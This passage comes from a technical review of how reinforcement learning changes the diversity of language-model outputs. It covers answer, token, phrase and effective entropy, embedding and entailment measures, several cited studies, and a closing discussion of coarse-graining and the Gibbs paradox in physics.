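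A fall in answer entropy may only mean that the model makes mistakes less often. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. The answer entropy is 1.75 nats. If training raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.7 and lowers that of each wrong answer to 0.05, the entropy falls to 1.15 nats, even if the model can still solve the problem in as many ways as before. Measuring the variety of solutions requires comparing the correct responses with one another.

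The "NA" label could also account for part of the fall. If half of a model's responses reached the length limit before giving an answer and the other half gave the correct answer, the answer entropy would be 0.69 nats. Training the model to finish within the limit could reduce this to zero without removing any real answer. This may have happened with ProRL, whose average response to the 2024 AIME problems shortened from 16,363 tokens to 7,786. It is a less likely explanation for DAPO-32B, whose starting model wrote short responses.

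The bias of the frequency estimate probably has the opposite effect. If the starting models had more rare answers than the trained ones, entropy fell by more than was measured.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could still solve the same questions when given many attempts. They counted a question as solved if at least one response passed the benchmark's check, with up to 8,192 attempts on mathematics questions and 2,048 on most others. Of 3,404 questions, ProRL solved 36 that its starting model did not, but failed on 163 that its starting model solved. AceReason-7B gained 28 questions and lost 56, and Skywork-OR1-7B gained 26 and lost 86.

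Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts may count as solved in one test but not in the next. But chance alone would not consistently produce more losses than gains. ProRL had a net loss even though its token-level entropy rose, so higher token-level entropy does not guarantee that a model will find more solutions.

### Answer entropy is a tiny part of string entropy

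The final answer is a function of the string, so the chain rule splits string entropy into two parts:

H(string) = H(answer) + H(string | answer)

For ProRL's starting model, the estimated string entropy is 4,590 nats, of which the answer accounts for only 1.30. Almost all of the entropy is in the reasoning and wording that lead to the answer. Even a response of 5,000 tokens, about half this model's average length, would have a string entropy of about 2,200 nats at 0.44 nats per token.

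If training made every final answer certain but changed nothing else, string entropy would fall by 1.30 nats. Spread over 10,422 tokens, that is about 0.0001 nats per token, far too small to show up in a token-level entropy reported to two decimal places. The large changes in token-level entropy that researchers report must therefore come almost entirely from changes in how the model reaches its answers.

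The total of 4,590 nats is approximate, because Wu and colleagues averaged within each response before averaging across responses of different lengths. They also describe the entropy as covering the whole vocabulary, although they sampled with top-p. Even if the true total were a tenth as large, it would be more than 300 times the answer entropy.

### The entropy of planning phrases

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) measures variety at a level between single tokens and final answers. It separates *planning tokens*, which belong to phrases that direct the reasoning, from *execution tokens*, which are all the rest, including calculations, substitutions and formatting.

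The planning phrases were found by extracting sequences of three to five words from a large collection of correct solutions, grouping those with similar embeddings, and keeping the 20% of groups that occurred in the most solutions. The published list includes "let's consider another case" and "the key insight is", but also common single words such as "so", "but" and "now".

They then counted how often each phrase occurred and applied Shannon's formula to the frequencies. In the Qwen models, this phrase entropy rose steadily during training, while the token-level entropy of execution tokens fell early on. In one Qwen model, overall token-level entropy stayed almost flat as phrase entropy rose. In MiMO-VL, a model that handles text and images, token-level entropy collapsed while phrase entropy stayed high.

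Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to execution tokens far outnumbering planning tokens. Average token entropy therefore falls when a model's arithmetic becomes more predictable, even if the model is trying more approaches. They conclude that a falling average can mislead developers into thinking that exploration has stopped.

Their results are also relevant to the high-entropy "forking" tokens described in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others may reflect choices of phrasing that do not affect the reasoning.

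### Phrase entropy does not measure the variety of answers

Wang, Xu and colleagues call their phrase entropy measure "semantic entropy", but it differs from the measure of that name by Kuhn and colleagues, which groups whole answers by meaning. Phrase entropy counts phrases wherever they occur and does not compare answers.

Suppose a model always writes the same solution to a problem, using two planning phrases once each. The phrase entropy is 1 bit. After training, the model always writes the same longer solution, which uses eight planning phrases once each, and the phrase entropy rises to 3 bits. String entropy and answer entropy are zero before and after training because the model never varies its response. Phrase entropy can therefore rise when each response uses a wider range of phrases, even if the responses do not differ more from one another.

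Longer responses could raise phrase entropy in two ways. A short solution may contain only phrases for setting up the problem, while a longer one also contains phrases for checking a result or going back a step. A longer text also provides more phrases to count, and small samples tend to miss rare ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that phrase entropy rose closely in step with response length. They take this as a sign that more sophisticated strategies need more room, but the correlation could also arise because longer responses raise the measure.

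One of their experiments suggests that length is not the whole explanation. When they trained a model with a bonus for token-level entropy, its responses grew uncontrollably long, but its phrase entropy stayed well below that of a model trained with their own method. They also removed a random 30% of the phrases from the list, and the curves barely changed. This shows that the result does not depend on the exact list, but it does not rule out an effect of length.

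A better test would count the same number of phrases per response before and after training. It would also compare responses to the same prompt and check whether they use different phrases at the same stage of the solution. An increase under these conditions would be much stronger evidence that the model was trying more approaches.

The findings about planning phrases and final answers are compatible. A model may learn to try several methods and check its work, which makes its planning phrases more varied and leads it to the same correct answer more often. Token-level entropy could rise or fall at the same time, depending mostly on the routine tokens, so none of the three measures can substitute for another.

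### Rewarding entropy at every token

Rewarding high entropy directly would be an obvious remedy if low entropy held models back. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested such an *entropy bonus* on the base model Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with their own method, *hierarchy-aware credit assignment* (HICRA), which encourages only the planning tokens.

HICRA replaces the advantage A of each planning token with A + 0.2|A|. An advantage of 1 becomes 1.2 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.8, so success reinforces planning tokens more and failure penalizes them less. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

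| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 14.8 |
| MATH500 | 77.6 | 57.4 | 80.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.7 | 50.3 | 55.1 |
| Minerva | 36.8 | 33.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.9 | 40.6 | 45.9 |

The bonus raised token-level entropy but lowered accuracy on five of the six benchmarks. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to needless variety in routine tokens, which made the responses wordier without improving the plans.

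Four of HICRA's six scores are identical to those of another training recipe in the same comparison, which may be a copying error. HICRA also outscored GRPO on most benchmarks with other Qwen models, but its results with a Llama model were mixed.

Other studies of entropy bonuses also report mixed results. Cui and colleagues found simple versions ineffective, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) notes that entropy bonuses do not work consistently in language models. Yu, Zhang and colleagues warn that very high entropy often accompanies gibberish and repetition.

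*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was higher at words that connect steps of reasoning, and that models tended to check and correct themselves when entropy was high. Its method adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage, so uncertain tokens in a response count for more, but it does not push the model directly towards higher entropy.

### Using answer entropy and token-level entropy together

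Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, use both token entropy and semantic entropy in one training method, called SENT. Before training, they sample eight responses to each problem, group them by final answer, and compute the entropy over the groups. They call this semantic entropy and use it to measure the problem's difficulty. The model trains first on problems with low semantic entropy and then on those with high semantic entropy.

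During training, SENT penalises changes at tokens where the model is nearly certain, on the view that these tokens are the most vulnerable to collapse. The penalty is four times as strong for low-entropy tokens that also have high covariance. High-entropy tokens receive no penalty.

Low answer entropy does not always mean that a problem is easy, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an answer entropy of zero. The published formula also weights each answer by the total probability of the sampled responses that give it, and these probabilities can differ greatly when responses are long. If one response's log probability is 20 nats higher than every other's, that response gets nearly all the weight, and the entropy is close to zero even if all eight answers differ. Counting the answers, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

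Cao and colleagues tested SENT on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy per attempt and the average share of problems solved at least once in 8, 16 or 32 attempts.

| Training | Accuracy per attempt (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.8 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 34.9 | 61.6 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 40.8 | 65.3 |
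| GRPO on high-entropy tokens only | 43.0 | 65.3 |
| SENT | 44.0 | 68.6 |

An entropy bonus helped here, unlike in the experiment by Wang, Xu and colleagues, but Cao and colleagues report that it made entropy grow excessively and training unstable. GRPO is a fairly weak baseline, because it left the model less accurate per attempt than before training. SENT beat training on only high-entropy tokens by one percentage point per attempt and about three points over repeated attempts. These scores measure how often the model finds a correct answer, so they do not show whether its correct solutions became more varied.

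## Diversity across post-training stages and among correct outputs

Reinforcement learning is usually the last post-training stage, so a model may have lost much of its diversity before reinforcement learning begins. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after each stage in 13 versions of Olmo 3, including their shared base model. In the two lines with supervised fine-tuning, nearly all of the loss came before reinforcement learning. The loss was large when they compared outputs by meaning, but on most tasks the wording became more varied. Part of the lost variety was wrong answers.

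### Four measures of the same outputs

Apart from the base model, the versions belong to three lines. *Think* models write out their reasoning before they reply, and *Instruct* models reply directly. Each of these two lines has one version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and one after reinforcement learning. The third line, *RL-Zero*, has six models that were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and differ mainly in what they were rewarded for.

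All the models sampled sixteen outputs for each prompt in fifteen tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts. The researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning before measuring anything, so the results describe only the final replies. They used four measures:

- *Word-level diversity* counts the distinct sequences of one to five words or tokens in the sixteen outputs. It divides the count by the number expected from random draws, which adjusts for length.
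- *Embedding diversity* is the average distance between the embeddings of two outputs, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
- *Entailment diversity* uses an entailment model to compare the sentences of two outputs position by position. It is near 0 if the outputs entail each other, near 1 if neither entails nor contradicts the other, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh entailments.
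- The Vendi Score is an effective number based on the same similarities as embedding diversity, so the two are not independent evidence.

The table gives averages over the tasks, calculated from the published results for each task. The entailment row leaves out the three programming tasks.

| Measure | Base | Final Think model | Final Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level diversity | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
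| Embedding diversity | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Entailment diversity | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Vendi Score | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The diversity measures diverged most on story prompts. After the full Think training, word-level diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied vocabulary and phrasing to express the same content.

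The rise in word-level diversity may also come from less repetition within each output, because the measure pools the words of all sixteen outputs. Suppose a model writes "A A A A" and "B B B B" before training, and "A B C D" twice afterward. The number of distinct tokens rises from two to four, although the outputs have become identical. Base models sampled at low temperature tend to repeat themselves, so this effect could explain some of the increase on story prompts. In both lines, word-level diversity fell on five of the fifteen tasks, including the grade-school word problems of GSM8K.

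Entailment diversity fell much less than embedding diversity, and in the Think line it rose slightly on four of the twelve tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, entailment diversity rose from 0.97 to 0.99 while embedding diversity fell by 79%.

The final models also compare differently under the two measures. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think and Instruct models have almost the same embedding diversity (0.091 and 0.090). But the Think model's entailment diversity is 1.04, which means its replies contradict each other more often than they agree, while the Instruct model's is 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the Think model's contradictions reflected several points of view or just inconsistency.

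Neither measure is reliable enough to settle this. Hoche and colleagues found that opposite claims about one topic can have nearly identical embeddings. The entailment measure compares two replies sentence by sentence, in order, so replies that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated.

### Which stage reduced diversity

The next table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

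| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three stages but lost diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Think's example responses came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Think therefore had little diversity left for DPO to remove, but Instruct still had a good deal.

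The Instruct line started its fine-tuning from the Think model that had just finished SFT, not from the base model, so this second round of fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. This suggests that broader data can restore some of the lost diversity. But the two datasets also differed in content and format, and there is only one pair of lines to compare, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of source models.

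The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. For the RL-Zero models, the share of diversity left ranged from 71% on one set of news summaries to 105% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

In the Think line, reinforcement learning made the wording more uniform, but embedding diversity rose. Entailment diversity, which should also respond to content, mostly fell.

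| Measure | Before | After | Tasks where it rose | Tasks where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level diversity | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1 | 12 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.104 | 0.117 | 13 | 2 |
| Entailment diversity | 0.96 | 0.93 | 2 | 9 |

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning standardised the surface form while broadening the content. The evidence for broader content is based only on the embeddings, and the increase is small. When measured with the entailment model, the content narrowed slightly.

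They also made the Think models answer without reasoning, to test whether reasoning first caused the uniform replies. On most tasks this barely changed embedding diversity, so they conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the trained weights rather than the reasoning format. But some tasks were clear exceptions. On summaries of Reddit posts, turning off reasoning doubled the final model's embedding diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. A language model judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%.

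### Removing wrong outputs

If much of a model's variety consists of mistakes, losing that variety is an improvement. Researchers can check for this by discarding the wrong outputs and measuring the diversity of the rest. Filtering by correctness changes which outputs are compared, whereas grouping changes the rule for which outputs count as the same.

The chain rule separates the two sources of variety. Let Z be the probability that an output is correct, and let C record whether it is. C is a function of the string X, so

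H(X) = H(C) + Z × H(X|correct) + (1 − Z) × H(X|wrong)

Suppose a model gives a correct answer half the time, in one of two equally likely wordings, and otherwise gives one of 32 equally likely wrong answers. Its string entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 4 bits. If training removes all the wrong answers, string entropy falls to 1 bit, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

Merging outcomes can never raise entropy, but filtering out incorrect ones can. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and divides the other 10% equally among eight correct wordings. The string entropy is 0.77 bits over all outputs and 3 bits over only the correct ones.

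Karouzos and colleagues applied such a filter to six tasks with checkable answers. They compared the fall in embedding diversity over all sixteen outputs with the fall over correct outputs only. The table gives both falls for the final Instruct model. The last column gives the second fall as a percentage of the first, so a high percentage means the correct outputs themselves became more alike.

| Task | All outputs, base → Instruct | Correct outputs, base → Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
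|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programming exercises) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

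Nearly all of the lost diversity was therefore genuine narrowing on IFEval and the loss of wrong programs on HumanEval. MBPP lies in between, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper's text reports that genuine narrowing made up 83.4% of the loss on IFEval and 38% on MBPP, but the shares calculated from its published scores are 91% and 62% for Instruct and about 95% and 65% for Think. The 38% for MBPP may be the share due to lost errors, since 100 − 62 = 38, but this would not explain the difference for IFEval. In both sets of figures, genuine narrowing accounts for a larger share of the loss on IFEval than on MBPP.

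The filter also changes which problems contribute to the average. Distances between correct outputs exist only if a model solves a problem at least twice in sixteen attempts. The base model solved few HumanEval problems, so its score of 0.123 covers a small and probably easy subset, while the Instruct model's 0.091 covers almost all the problems. The 10% figure is therefore much less certain than the others.

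The rule for comparing outputs still matters after incorrect answers are filtered out. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Think models keep more diversity among correct answers than Instruct models. On MBPP, embedding-based diversity is slightly higher for Think (0.064) than for Instruct (0.058). But when they compared the syntax trees of correct MBPP programs, Instruct scored higher (0.69) than Think (0.59), and the base model scored highest (0.93).

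They argue that diversity among correct outputs determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling. Majority voting, which picks the most common of sixteen final answers, raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4. On algebra problems, two models were each about 49% accurate, but the one with twice the diversity among correct outputs gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7.

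Variety among correct solutions cannot itself change a vote, because all correct solutions to such a problem give the same final answer. The gain from voting depends on how often that answer appears and how widely the wrong answers are scattered. Models with varied correct solutions may also have widely scattered wrong answers, which would explain the correlation.

### Effective entropy

A developer who wants varied solutions could reward entropy only among correct outputs. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose a measure for this purpose, called *effective entropy*. It uses Shannon's sum but leaves out every output that fails the automatic check:

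H_eff = −Σ p(x) log p(x), summed over valid outputs only

An ordinary entropy bonus also rewards a model for spreading probability over wrong outputs, which far outnumber correct ones. Fu and colleagues work out which distribution maximizes reward plus bonus when a correct output earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the bonus is β times the entropy in nats. Each correct output then has e^(1/β) times the probability of each wrong one. With 10 correct outputs and 10,000 wrong ones, the wrong outputs get about 4% of the total probability when β = 0.1 and about 87% when β = 0.2.

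If effective entropy replaces ordinary entropy in this calculation, the ideal distribution gives wrong outputs no probability and makes all correct outputs equally likely. The proof assumes that β is at most 1 and does not guarantee that actual training reaches this distribution.

Even the ideal, a uniform distribution over correct strings, would not make all solution methods equally likely. If a problem has two methods, one with 990 correct wordings and the other with 10, the first would appear 99% of the time. Effective entropy excludes wrong outputs but does not group the correct ones by method.

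It also depends on how often the model is right. Write Z for the total probability of valid outputs and q(x) = p(x)/Z for the distribution among them. Replacing p with Zq gives

H_eff = −Σ Zq(x) log (Zq(x)) = Z × H(q) − Z log Z

H(q) is the entropy among valid outputs, which is the relevant quantity for someone interested in varied solutions. The table shows effective entropy for hypothetical models whose valid outputs are equally likely.

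| Number of valid outputs | Z | Entropy among valid outputs (bits) | Effective entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 4 | 3.74 |

The first model scores higher than the second because it answers correctly much more often, even though the second has four times as many distinct correct solutions.

For long responses, effective entropy is almost exactly accuracy multiplied by the string entropy of correct responses, because the only other term, −Z log Z, is at most 0.53 bits. Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 2,000 nats. If training raises accuracy from 50% to 60% without changing their variety, effective entropy rises from about 1,000 nats to about 1,200. A rise in effective entropy during training is therefore weak evidence that solutions have become more varied. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the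 measure mixes accuracy with variety and that measuring the variety of strategies requires a separate test.

### Training with effective entropy

Fu and colleagues' method, *VEPO*, adds effective entropy, multiplied by a small constant, to the GRPO objective. Only correct responses get an extra push, which is proportional to −(1 + ln p), where p is the probability of the whole response. A response with a log-probability of −1,000 nats gets about twice the push of one at −500, so the method favours unlikely correct responses, which are often long.

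VEPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 58.9% to 61.1% for a model with seven billion parameters, and from 48.4% to 50.6% for one with 1.5 billion. In a control experiment, every correct response received the same extra reinforcement, regardless of its probability. The larger model reached 59.9%, so a little under half of its gain came from reinforcing all correct responses more strongly.

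For the separate test, they compared the strategies of the larger model after GRPO and after VEPO. They sampled 32 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems and kept the 441 problems on which each version gave at least eight correct responses. For each problem, they drew eight correct responses from each version, removed the final answers and grouped the remaining text by embedding similarity. They repeated the draw 10,000 times and averaged the results.

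Taking eight correct responses from each version prevents the more accurate one from showing more strategies just because it has more correct responses. The Olmo study computed Vendi Scores for correct outputs without equalizing their number. On GSM8K, the base model had about 8.5 correct outputs per problem and the Think model had about 15.

The researchers based the threshold for "same strategy" on the judgments of two annotators with mathematical training, who labelled pairs of solutions without knowing which version had written them. They fixed the threshold before comparing the versions. On held-out pairs, 88% of the matches the procedure identified were correct, and it found 84% of the true matches.

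| Measure per problem | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies among eight correct responses | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Share of the most common strategy | 68% | 61% |

The difference of 0.37 strategies has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.50. It was only slightly smaller with a different embedding model (0.31) or among responses of similar length (0.34). This difference is much better evidence of varied solutions than effective entropy is.

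The comparison covers only 441 problems, leaving out those that either version rarely solved, where new strategies might be most useful. It also compares two ways of training, so it does not show whether VEPO gave the model more strategies than it had before reinforcement learning. There is no count for the control version, so the increase could come partly from the stronger reinforcement of correct responses.

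### Continuations from the same point

Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, compared models before and after RLVR at points where correct solutions are known to diverge. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions that four strong models wrote for 235 AIME problems. A language model split the solutions into steps, and another merged steps with the same mathematical meaning. This produced a tree for each problem, in which the branches are different ways to continue the solution.

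They chose 200 points in these trees and had each model continue from each point 128 times. The judge model then grouped the continuations by meaning. The "before" models had already been trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a form of SFT called *distillation*. The table gives the average changes after RLVR.

| Quantity | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations in the largest group | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
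| Semantic entropy | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of groups observed | −2.25 | −7.97 |

The models therefore expressed fewer meanings after RLVR than before it, with the same starting text and number of samples. Five of the 100 judge decisions checked by hand were wrong.

In a second test, Saha and colleagues gave the models pairs of fixed continuations to choose between. One pair differed only in wording, and the other differed in meaning. They calculated the entropy of each choice from the probabilities of the continuations. Compared with distillation, RLVR lowered the entropy of the choice between meanings in all four model families they tested, so its effect was not limited to phrasing. It also lowered the entropy of the choice between wordings, clearly in three families. The fall was larger for meanings than for wordings in three families, although the difference was not statistically significant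 for Qwen3-8B.

In this second test, Saha and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over tokens before comparing continuations, so the entropies are not those of the models' actual choices. If two 20-token continuations have total log-probabilities of −20 and −40 nats, the first is e²⁰ times as likely as the second. After averaging, the values are −1 and −2, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Averaging therefore makes practically certain choices look uncertain. Saha and colleagues report that using totals instead does not change their conclusions.

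Neither mathematical test fully distinguishes a loss of strategies from a drop in errors. The 128 continuations included incorrect ones, so semantic entropy could have fallen partly because there were fewer mistakes.

### Mazes without illegal moves

Mazes make that separation easier, because a program can tell whether a move is legal. Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on correct routes through mazes and then applied RLVR. They tested the model before and after RLVR on 500 mazes, first normally and then with every move into a wall blocked. In a third test, they blocked moves along the shortest route, leaving a slightly longer route open.

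| Condition | Mazes solved before RLVR | Mazes solved after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| No moves into walls | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| No moves along the shortest route | 3.8% | 4.6% |

The RLVR version solved more mazes than the earlier version under normal conditions, but far fewer when illegal moves were blocked. Its advantage must therefore have come largely from avoiding walls, and RLVR seems to have made the model worse at choosing among legal moves. The authors interpret this as a loss of variety among valid routes. In the third test, the RLVR version also lost a larger share of its successes than the earlier version, which would fit a stronger tendency to follow one route.

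The share of mazes solved is only indirect evidence of variety, since a model could choose badly among legal moves while still varying its choices. A more direct measure is the entropy of the positions visited over 1,000 attempts at a maze. This fell from 2.34 to 1.81 after RLVR, but the model could make illegal moves in these attempts. Together, the two results are reasonable evidence that valid routes became less varied, although neither is enough to establish this alone.

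Less variety did not make the model worse at recovering from mistakes. At dead ends, the average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. Saha and colleagues also tested recovery in the mathematical models by inserting an irrelevant step from another problem into a partial solution. In all four families, the RLVR version was 4 to 29 percentage points more likely than the distilled one to still reach the correct answer.

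### When nonsense counts as diversity

Open-ended conversation has no automatic check to filter out bad outputs, so meaningless text can score high on a measure of semantic distance. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found this in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, where they let language models talk to one another for 200 to 1,000 rounds, usually in groups of three and without a set topic.

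They embedded each block of ten rounds and measured two distances. *Within-run diversity* is the distance between the current block and the first block of the same conversation. *Cross-run diversity* is the average distance between separate conversations at the same stage. Vocabulary grew throughout, but the conversations stayed fairly close to their starting points and to one another.

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention, including different prompts, mixtures of models and larger groups. Only one, reinforcement learning that rewarded a Qwen model for varied output, produced a statistically significant rise in cross-run diversity. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the trained models had degenerated into repeating strings of often meaningless text. The string differed between conversations, which moved the conversations further apart in the embedding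 space. Within-run diversity did not reliably improve.

High temperature had the opposite effect on the same measure. Raising it from 0 to 2 multiplied the cumulative vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 by about 36, while cross-run diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.02 and within-run diversity from 0.15 to 0.02. Text sampled at a temperature of 2 is usually close to random, and long passages of random words may have similar embeddings regardless of which words they contain. If so, nonsense lowered the measured distance between conversations here, although it raised that distance in the other experiment.

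## Choosing a grouping, in physics and for language models

Two researchers can correctly group the same outputs and still disagree about diversity if one groups by strategy and the other by final answer. Shannon's formula gives no reason to prefer either grouping. Physicists have argued about how to choose a grouping since the nineteenth century, and most of their answers base it on what someone can measure, control or predict. That idea also applies to text, although much of the physics behind it does not.

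### What physicists ask of a grouping

Jaynes (1965) argued in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* that a physical object has no single entropy, so asking for its entropy is meaningless until someone names the variables. For example, the entropy of a Rochelle salt crystal is a function of temperature and pressure in experiments that vary those two, but a different function in experiments that vary temperature, strain and electric polarisation.

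Jaynes nevertheless rejected coarse-graining as an explanation of the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. He objected specifically to averaging the probabilities within each macrostate so that the Gibbs entropy, which is otherwise constant, can rise. The rise then comes from the averaging rather than from the gas. The averaged and original distributions also predict the same measurements, so the difference between their entropies cannot be part of the entropy that experimenters measure.

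His own explanation starts from what an experimenter can control. Setting a few macroscopic variables leaves the gas free to be in any microstate within a region of volume W₀. Under the laws of mechanics, this region evolves into another of equal volume. For the experiment to give the same macroscopic result every time, all of this new region must fit inside the set of microstates compatible with that result. That set therefore has a volume of at least W₀, so Boltzmann's *k* log *W* cannot fall in a reproducible experiment. This argument does not average probabilities, but it still needs a grouping, because both volumes depend on which macroscopic variables are chosen.

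Goldstein and colleagues also defend *k* log *W*, and argue that away from equilibrium it is the quantity that matches thermodynamic entropy. They count Jaynes among their opponents because he links entropy to an observer's knowledge. In one example, a closed room contains a battery-powered heater, and nobody knows whether it is on. After ten minutes, the room's entropy is S₃ if the heater was on and a lower value, S₁, if it was off. An observer who thinks both equally likely gets a Gibbs entropy of (S₁ + S₃)/2 + *k* ln 2, which is wrong in either case. They also point out that heat flows from hot to cold in distant stars, even though no observer is there.

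The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since both calculate entropy from a list of macroscopic variables, and Goldstein and colleagues concede that people choose the list. But they argue that the result is still an objective answer to a question that interests people.

If people choose the variables, some choices should be better than others. Goldstein and Lebowitz (2004), in *On the (Boltzmann) entropy of non-equilibrium systems*, propose looking for the smallest set of variables whose present values are enough to predict their future values. They give the example of ink spreading through a glass of water. They divide the glass into many small cubes and record the share of ink in each, and a diffusion equation predicts how the shares change. The exact number of cubes hardly affects the entropy, as long as there are far fewer cubes than ink molecules.

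A set of variables can also be too small. Goldstein and Lebowitz discuss an example from Jaynes, a dense gas whose particles start out moving faster than they will at equilibrium. As the particles slow down, the entropy calculated only from their positions and velocities falls, which seems to violate the second law. Goldstein and Lebowitz solve the problem by adding a variable for the total energy, which includes the energy from the forces between particles.

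Grad (1961), in *The Many Faces of Entropy*, gives the most permissive answer. One system may have many useful entropies, and in choosing among them "the interests of the individual are paramount". An engineer who studies air flow in a wind tunnel uses an entropy for air and ignores the diffusion of oxygen into nitrogen. Someone who separates uranium isotopes cannot ignore diffusion, even though the isotopes are far more alike than oxygen and nitrogen. Grad rejects the idea that only the most detailed description is correct. If it were, a discovery in a distant laboratory could change the entropy of a gas that someone else was studying, without that person noticing.

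### The Gibbs paradox

The standard test case for these positions is a box with a partition down the middle. Each half has volume V and contains N gas particles at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition, and the gases mix.

If the two gases are different, every particle now has twice as much room. The volume of possible microstates doubles once for each of the 2N particles, so it grows by a factor of 2²ᴺ, and the entropy rises by 2Nk ln 2.

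If the gases are the same, arrangements that differ only by a swap of particles count as one. N particles can trade places in N! ways, so each half contributes Vᴺ/N! before the mixing, and the whole box contributes (2V)²ᴺ/(2N)! afterwards. The ratio of the two totals is

2²ᴺ × (N!)² / (2N)!

For large N this is approximately √(πN), so the entropy rises by only about ½*k* ln(πN). This rise is real, because the number of particles in each half can now vary. The table shows how quickly it becomes negligible in comparison as N grows.

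| Particles in each half | Rise for different gases | Rise for the same gas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39*k* | 0.69*k* |
| 4 | 5.55*k* | 1.30*k* |
| 100 | 139*k* | 2.88*k* |
| 10²² | 1.39 × 10²² *k* | 25.9*k* |

Physicists therefore say that mixing a gas with itself adds no entropy. The puzzle, which Gibbs discussed in the 1870s, is that the entropy increase from mixing different gases does not depend on how different they are. Mixing two almost identical gases would still add the full 2N*k* ln 2.

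Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, credits Gibbs with the solution. After two different gases mix, restoring the original state means returning each gas to its own half, which takes work. If both halves held the same gas, putting the partition back is enough, because the thermodynamic state does not record which half a particle came from. The entropy jumps between the two cases because restoring the original state means something different in each.

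To show that the choice has physical consequences, Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds, identical except that only one can pass through "whifnium", an undiscovered element. Until whifnium is discovered, a mixing entropy of zero correctly predicts every experiment with argon. Afterwards, engineers can build a whifnium piston that lets one kind of argon through while the other pushes against it. With a second piston that lets only the other kind through, they can extract work equal to the temperature times the mixing entropy, about 1.7 kilojoules at room temperature for one mole of argon in total. An observer who still believed in a single kind of argon would see heat turn entirely into work, apparently violating the second law.

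Jaynes concludes that the second law holds for a chosen set of variables only while nobody manipulates a variable outside that set. An apparent violation is a reason to look for a missing variable. Physicists can still treat argon as one gas after the discovery, as long as they do so consistently and don't use whifnium.

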